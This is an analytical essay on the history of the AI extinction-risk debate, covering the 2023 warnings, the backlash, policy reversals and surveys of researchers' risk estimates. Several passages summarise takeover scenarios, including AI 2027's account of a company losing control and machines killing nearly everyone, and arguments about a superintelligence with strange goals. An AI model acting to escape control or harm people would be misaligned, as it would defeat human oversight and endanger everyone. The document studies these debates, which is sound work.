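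The closure shows how little Oxford had committed itself to the study of existential risk, which after nearly two decades still had no secure place in the university despite the institute's fame. FHI's temporary contracts and outside money made it easy to shut. The closure does not show that academics had rejected the subject, since a faculty can tire of an institute for reasons unrelated to its ideas. CSER and CHAI work on many of the same questions, and their universities kept them open.

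### The pull of the companies

Many of the people who want to study the risk would now rather do it outside universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any computer science department could afford. The average doctoral stipend in computing was about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some employees get little more access than academics do.

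Industry also influences researchers who stay at universities. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own mainstream publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. *Whose Safety?* describes a less direct influence, in which companies' own safety frameworks determine which tests people build, and those tests affect which research can win grants and get published.

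Inside a company the limits are more explicit. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers having room for research with no commercial use, but thinks that would be harder now. A former colleague described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, which led people to avoid projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. In another account, a former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

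## 2023 to mid-2026: Public warnings, the backlash and the loss of attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon anyone with a web browser could talk to a machine that wrote passable essays and computer code. People who worried about superintelligence no longer had to begin by asking listeners to imagine such a machine. In the spring of 2023, four warnings made international news, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed the last one.

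### Four warnings in ten weeks

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies. The total later passed 31,000. Members of the public could sign on FLI's website, although some accounts describe all the signatories as experts.

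The pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for was narrower than many people assumed. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not stop AI research in general or affect products already on the market. Still, no leading company paused, and in July 2023 Musk announced his own AI company.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs, and argued that governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. This follows fairly naturally if everyone will otherwise die, but most readers of *Time* had probably never considered that premise, and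 the proposed airstrikes were easy to criticise.

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least thirty years away, but he no longer believed this. AI researchers could hardly dismiss him as an outsider, because he was a pioneer of the neural networks behind ChatGPT.

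The fourth warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its single 22-word sentence called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. He said that many people in AI would admit their worries only in private, so even their colleagues wrongly believed that only a handful were worried.

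The statement was short enough for people to sign it for different reasons. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), a few days after signing, that he didn't think AI threatened human extinction at all. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and was surprised by the headlines about experts warning of extinction. The signatures show that serious people were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction", which was new, but they are a poor measure of how many expected extinction.

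### Governments respond

Politicians reacted faster than usual. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* describes a meeting that May where Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed regulation with President Biden and Vice President Harris. Altman then asked the Senate to regulate his industry. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, though the promise was unenforceable. Biden's executive order of 30 October went further and required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. It also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

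Two days later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention extinction. Three of the four round tables on risks were about misuse, sudden advances in ability and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

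The summit's most durable product was the AI Safety Institute, an agency Britain announced there to test advanced models. The United States also announced one. The governments commissioned the review of evidence that became Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, and agreed to meet again in South Korea and France. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price noted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the question of existential risk from AI had been on "some surprising tables lately", including those in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

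### The backlash

Many academics were appalled by this success. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already replied to Hinton and the pause letter in mid-May. They complained that people were presenting science fiction as science, when other experts had been warning for years about harm AI was already doing. FLI had cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the dangers of language models in support of its pause letter. They objected that the dangers they meant were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power.

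On 27 June *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its two main arguments appear in an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social effects of AI. The first is that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. The second is that talk of extinction lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and decide who counts as an expert. The editors wanted the British summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk from them.

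Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a blog post not very sympathetic to the doomsayers, objected that *Nature*'s editors had dismissed the danger "pretty summarily, without engagement". This is fair, because both of the editors' arguments are about the effects of the warnings, not whether the warnings are true.

Some of the suspicion about companies concerned licensing. The Conversation pointed out that Altman wanted the government to license developers, and quoted the head of a rival company, who thought licences "are a kinda moat". Start-ups may be unable to afford the paperwork that a large firm can. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be dangerous long before a rogue AI, and that the executives who had signed were the people best placed to use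 the technology to gather wealth and control. Kantrowitz (2023), in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, allowed that the doomsayers might be sincere but thought that others were exploiting them, harming developers who release their models freely. Alex Hanna and Bender added in Scientific American that too much of the research behind AI policy came from companies or from academics with industry money, and that much of it was impossible to reproduce.

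Some of this is right, since Altman did ask for licences and a licensing system could well have protected OpenAI. But companies had interests on both sides of the debate. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, worried that speculation about the future would crowd out nearer problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate an absurd use of the public's attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed everyone else, which is a simpler explanation than the claim that the warnings fed the investment boom.

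Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most ambitious version of the case in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They argued that the people racing to build general AI and the people warning about it come from the same intellectual tradition, and that both expect such a machine to bring either utopia or ruin. In their view, the warnings help make the project look momentous and inevitable, while it already harms workers and poorer communities. They also argued that nobody can write a complete safety test for a machine that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a bridge, or researchers a drug, against its stated purpose. They recommended building narrow systems for defined tasks instead.

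The engineering point seems to me the paper's best, but it fits poorly with the rest. If nobody can test a general AI system for safety, that is a reason to worry more about companies building one.

### Finite attention and the asteroid

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay of July 2023, did engage with the danger itself. They were AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google. They accepted that AI might cause millions of deaths through accidents or misuse, and that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was possible. They thought it extremely unlikely, for roughly these reasons:

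1. One species usually wipes out another by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these to us, and it depends on people for its electricity and chips.
2. A superintelligence could do without people only if machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and the building of power plants.
3. That would take a long time, and each stage would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and step in.

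The first step describes the present, and a capable system that needed people for another ten years could wait. The third assumes that somebody is in charge of the checkpoints. But a company automates a port to save money, and nobody has the job of working out whether this port, together with the other automated ports and factories, has made humanity dispensable.

Their argument about priorities is stronger. Legislatures pass only so many laws a year, and people pay attention to what others pay attention to. An asteroid could kill everyone, but humanity spends little on deflecting them because a strike is unlikely and other problems are pressing. They also gave an example of priorities that would conflict even with a larger budget. A rule against releasing powerful models openly might help prevent a rogue AI, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to examine those models and easier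 for a few firms to form a monopoly.

They compared the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, then any chance above zero outweighs everything else. But the case doesn't need infinities. Price, replying to *Nature*, relied on the ordinary safety rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. He used commercial aviation as a rough guide, with about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in every ten million flights. A one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to an average of 800 deaths.

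So *Nature* would have needed great confidence to call the warnings "fearmongering narratives", and Price saw no sign that its editors had assembled the expertise to justify it. He answered the objection that anyone can demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster by pointing out that leading scientists were raising this one and that the probabilities they gave were far from tiny. Price co-founded CSER, so he is not neutral, but his answer to the editorial looks correct. It works less well against the *Noema* essay. His rule covers when to take a risk seriously, and Richards and colleagues were willing to fund some research on extinction. They disputed how much, and deciding that requires an estimate of the probability, which people already disagreed about.

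Price thought the same community should work on both kinds of risk, and so did Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. This is sensible advice if attention to one doesn't reduce attention to the other, but in 2023 people on both sides had almost no evidence for their claims about whether it does.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

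Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, and a fourth group read none. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity, the second about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

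The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings compared with people who read no headlines:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
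|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven reported changes are upward, though only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, just missed significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The fall was probably due to chance, because the third experiment was larger, used the same question and showed no similar fall. The narrow miss alone would not be enough reason to dismiss it. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

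This is good evidence that a frightening article doesn't make its readers forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the dispute of 2023, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, while a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to choose between them. The experiments also measured only the immediate effect of five headlines, so they can't show what three years of such headlines would do. Hoes drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

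Data from outside the laboratory are rougher but bear more directly on money and institutions. Late in 2023 someone working in AI governance, who admitted to being nearer the extinction camp, collected some. Google searches for prominent critics such as Bender and Gebru, and for organisations that study present harms, mostly held steady or rose after that spring's burst of extinction coverage. Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

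The same analysis used search data from January 2022 onwards to try to separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Bender, but a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These figures depend on the assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is almost certainly false in a year when AI was in the news every day. The ethicists' budgets rose, but they might have received even more funding if nobody had mentioned extinction.

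Neither piece of work can rule out an effect on the people who set agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence on policymakers from 2023 is mixed. Biden's order covered almost every worry, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, but the Bletchley summit gave present harms one of its four round tables. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from immediate problems. The paper argues that even this way of dividing the subject suited rich countries and left out what AI-driven misinformation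 could do in places like Kenya.

### The subject loses its audience

Extinction did not hold people's attention, although those arguing over distraction had assumed it would. By the end of 2023, searches about existential risk had fallen back towards their earlier level. In February 2024 Axios wrote that most people ignored or dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out the species because it seemed "too ludicrous to be true". A September 2026 Bloomberg article, carried in Greek by insider.gr, said that for most of the previous two years the doomsayers had seemed to be losing the argument, while attention went to AI's economic promise and economic dangers.

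Their largest political defeat came in California. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and both houses passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on size and cost, when a smaller one used in a dangerous setting might do as much harm, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

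OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, which is evidence against the theory that extinction warnings were a scheme to win regulation that suited large firms. A critic can answer that companies like general warnings and dislike specific duties, which fits the facts better. It also makes the theory less alarming, since a legislator could then test whether the companies meant their warnings by proposing such duties. California did so with some success a year later, when Newsom signed the milder transparency law of 2025.

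The change was sharper in Washington, where Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The French had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote investment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

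That same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Ministers kept the work on catastrophic misuse but dropped the part that the ethicists cared about. One renaming doesn't prove much, but in this case present harms did not gain when extinction went out of fashion, as they might have if the two concerns had been competing for attention. The government had grown impatient with caution and was cutting back on the language of both.

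The loss of public attention began before any of these decisions, so they cannot have started it. They better explain why officials stopped raising the subject. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, suggests that public attention faded because people began using AI for work, for school and "to plan our kids' birthday parties". Everyday use may have made AI less frightening. The explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and it may overstate the change. Polls from these years do not show the worry disappearing, so people may have stopped talking about extinction without deciding that the danger was unreal.

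*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), concluded that messages about extinction "have not produced sustained mobilization". It argued that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an AI takeover and their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach's team recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Nature*'s editors had given similar advice because they thought extinction was the wrong subject, whereas the campaigners thought it was an ineffective way to win support. Like the Zurich experiments, the campaigners' test measured immediate reactions to messages, which are weak evidence of whether people will turn up to a meeting next year.

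### A scenario, a book and another statement

Warnings of AI catastrophe still found readers while attention to the subject declined. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It describes, almost month by month, how an AI company might automate its own research and lose control of the result. In one ending the developers slow down in time, and in the other the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. *AI 2027* answered an old complaint that such warnings were too vague, by giving dates and mechanisms that readers could check as the months passed. Even Vance told an interviewer that May that he had read it.

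Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made by anything like current training methods would have strange goals and no reason to leave people alive. The book became a bestseller that September. NPR (2025) gave its audience a reading list with a short version of the book's case and a rebuttal that treated people who make that case as the industry's "useful idiots". Critics had already made the rebuttal's argument in 2023, and Ball repeated it in the autumn of 2026 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.

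In October 2025 FLI published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signatories spanned a far wider political range than in 2023. But the heads of the leading AI companies, who had earlier called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, did not sign.

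Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review* that began "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer". Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among those interviewed, and they were still worried. The wider public took notice again only in the summer of 2026, and by September Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was reporting an online panic.

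In April 2026, nearly three years after its editors told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, *Nature* ran a feature that cited a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, believe it is the largest of its kind. They began it because they suspected that a few powerful people had been speaking for everyone else.

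## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Surveys of AI researchers get different results on extinction risk depending on the kind of question they ask. In December 2024, half of those who answered one survey gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. A few months earlier, only about 3 percent of the researchers in another survey mentioned such a danger when they described what worried them most about AI. Both findings are probably roughly right for the people who answered, but people who want the experts on their side tend to quote only one of them.

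### Early polls

Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in about 1972 on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount Michie's poll and report a more detailed survey of their own, which they ran between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each participant then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column gives the average share for the worst outcome:

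| Group | Answers | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of groups. Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The 8 percent from the most-cited authors is a better guide to mainstream opinion, though it comes from only 29 people and applies only if human-level machines arrive. It is still higher than the AAAI panel's sceptical report, four years earlier, would have led readers to expect.

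### The AI Impacts surveys

Most of the figures journalists quote come from surveys by AI Impacts, a forecasting group that has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes to every author she can find who has recently published at leading machine-learning venues. The first two surveys drew on authors from two venues, and the later ones drew on six.

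| Fieldwork | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

"High-level machine intelligence" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. In 2016, Grace's team asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example. From 2022 they also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, so a newspaper that reports the answers as the chance of extinction overstates them. AI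 Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to extinction itself, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments.

By 2023 there were three versions of this question, and the survey software assigned one to each respondent at random. One was general, one was limited to the next hundred years, and one covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for the one about control. The general median should be at least as high as the other, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The most likely explanation is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably makes it easier to imagine.

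Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but those who estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation gave 2098. A RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

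According to press reports, AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives detailed figures. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent at least a 25 percent chance.

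Although 72 percent of the researchers wanted more research on AI safety, they were divided on the pace of development. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent chose slower, and 29 percent chose the current speed.

The median has doubled since 2023, but opinion has changed less than that suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when the share choosing 10 or more passes one half. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that this share was already between 38 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the question. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, and some of the increase may be due to a different mix of respondents. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so, like those in the earlier surveys, they record past views.

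### Why the mean was three times the median

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order of size. The mean is the total divided by the number of people. Suppose ten researchers give these answers, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 79

The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5. The answers total 162, so the mean is 16.2. If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 79 to 29, the mean would fall to 11.2 and the median would stay the same. Statisticians call a distribution like this skewed. No answer can be more than 5 points below the median, but a few are far above it and pull the mean up.

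The researchers' answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1 to 25 percent, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

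The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is arguably more useful to someone deciding what to do, because if you can't tell which researchers are right, you might reasonably weight their answers equally. Neither figure shows whether researchers share a view of the danger, since either could be 10 percent if everyone gave that answer or if answers ranged from zero to 70.

People who ask a chatbot will get a misleading impression of agreement. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, including the published surveys.

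### Dietterich's objection and the people who didn't reply

In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

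Dietterich is right about the assumption in the question on "extremely bad" outcomes. But the questions about extinction or disempowerment don't contain it, and anybody who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero. Grace replied that people ought to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She later added that many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried, which, if true, would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She largely agrees with him about the quality of the forecasts. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates and doesn't claim they are reliable.

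After this exchange, I think the survey is still a reasonable measure of opinion but a poor measure of risk. Van Erven's complaint also applies mainly to using it to measure risk, since people can have an opinion about a danger without knowing how it would come about.

Dietterich's refusal raises another problem, non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. In 2023, 85 percent of those invited did not answer. If all of them put the risk at zero, the true median would be zero. That is implausible, but the response rate alone can't rule it out, so the case for trusting the result depends on indirect checks.

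AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its survey overrepresented researchers worried about AI risk. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end, so few of them quit over the questions about extinction. Women were less likely than men to respond and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's overall estimates.

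Researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. This is the best check on whether worried activists produced the result, and it is good evidence that they didn't, because someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to fill in a survey to raise the alarm about it. The finding also supports Dietterich, because it means that some of the answers were first impressions.

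Surveys without these precautions can produce very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an almost identical question from people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

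It is also unclear whether people mean the small numbers they write down. In a 2023 study, researchers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than other people's. Grace answers that a person who believed the odds were one in a million would round to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others, which is hard to explain if the numbers were only a careless way of saying the risk was tiny. Her answer is fairly persuasive, although it doesn't settle which format gives better estimates.

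In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey avoided the problem with probability estimates by asking specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with various statements. Of the 327 researchers in its main sample, 36 percent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The word "plausibly" makes the statement easier to agree with, but the comparison with nuclear war makes it harder. The sample was only about 5 percent of the researchers the organisers wanted to represent, so here too the respondents may not be representative. Still, the result shows that researchers expressed this concern in response to questions other than AI Impacts', and before ChatGPT was released.

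### What researchers mention unprompted

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked a much more open question in the summer of 2024: "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents could write anything they liked. The survey reached 4,260 researchers in more than 90 countries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them by hand. These are some of the results from the 3,718 answers that the team coded:

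| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people raised existential risk, and more people complained about hype. The share was similar in universities and companies. Karanam concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry about who uses it and how.

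The categories add up to about 137 percent, so the team must have put some answers in more than one. The 3.4 percent may therefore include people who mentioned extinction alongside another worry. The team also put some closely related answers in other categories. In the example for "disempowerment", a researcher feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, which could easily count as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition. In the example for "safety", a researcher warned that general AI is approaching before people are ready for it.

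Adding together the answers about existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and disempowerment gives a generous total of 12 percent, or less if any answers fall into more than one category. By this count, 3.4 percent is too low as a measure of concern about advanced AI, but Karanam's main conclusion still holds, because at least 88 percent of the answers were about something else.

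The survey provides less information about misuse as a route to catastrophe, because few of the respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case. Someone who wrote about "bad actors" might have been thinking of fake reviews or of an engineered pathogen.

Non-response is at least as serious a problem here as in the AI Impacts surveys. Grace puts the response rate at 4 percent and says the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, but a 4 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for bias. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) also pointed out that the team collected the answers before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

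### How 3 percent and 78 percent can both be true

In another survey, which seems to point the other way, 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

A researcher can give different answers to two surveys without changing her mind or contradicting herself. For example, someone who builds software for reading X-rays might tell the UCL team, in response to an open-ended question about what worries her most about AI, that doctors will trust her software too much. A month later, she might agree in another survey that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because it would be odd to say that they shouldn't be. If every researcher answered as she did, 0 percent would name existential risk in the first survey, and 100 percent would agree in the second that researchers should be concerned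 about catastrophic risks.

An open question measures which worries come to mind, and the figure for any single worry tends to be low because people write down only one or two things. They may also think first of their own work or something they have recently read. Agreement with the statement in a closed question tends to be high when the statement sounds responsible and agreeing requires nothing of the respondent. The statement that 78 percent agreed with was also quite mild. A researcher can believe that her colleagues should be concerned about catastrophes without expecting one, and she may not have been thinking of extinction.

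The two surveys questioned different people, which could explain part of the gap. But a similar gap appears within AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 83 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that makes it easier to spread false information, 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and around 70 percent for dangerous groups getting hold of tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46 percent did so for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Many researchers evidently consider the worst outcomes possible but worry more about other risks.

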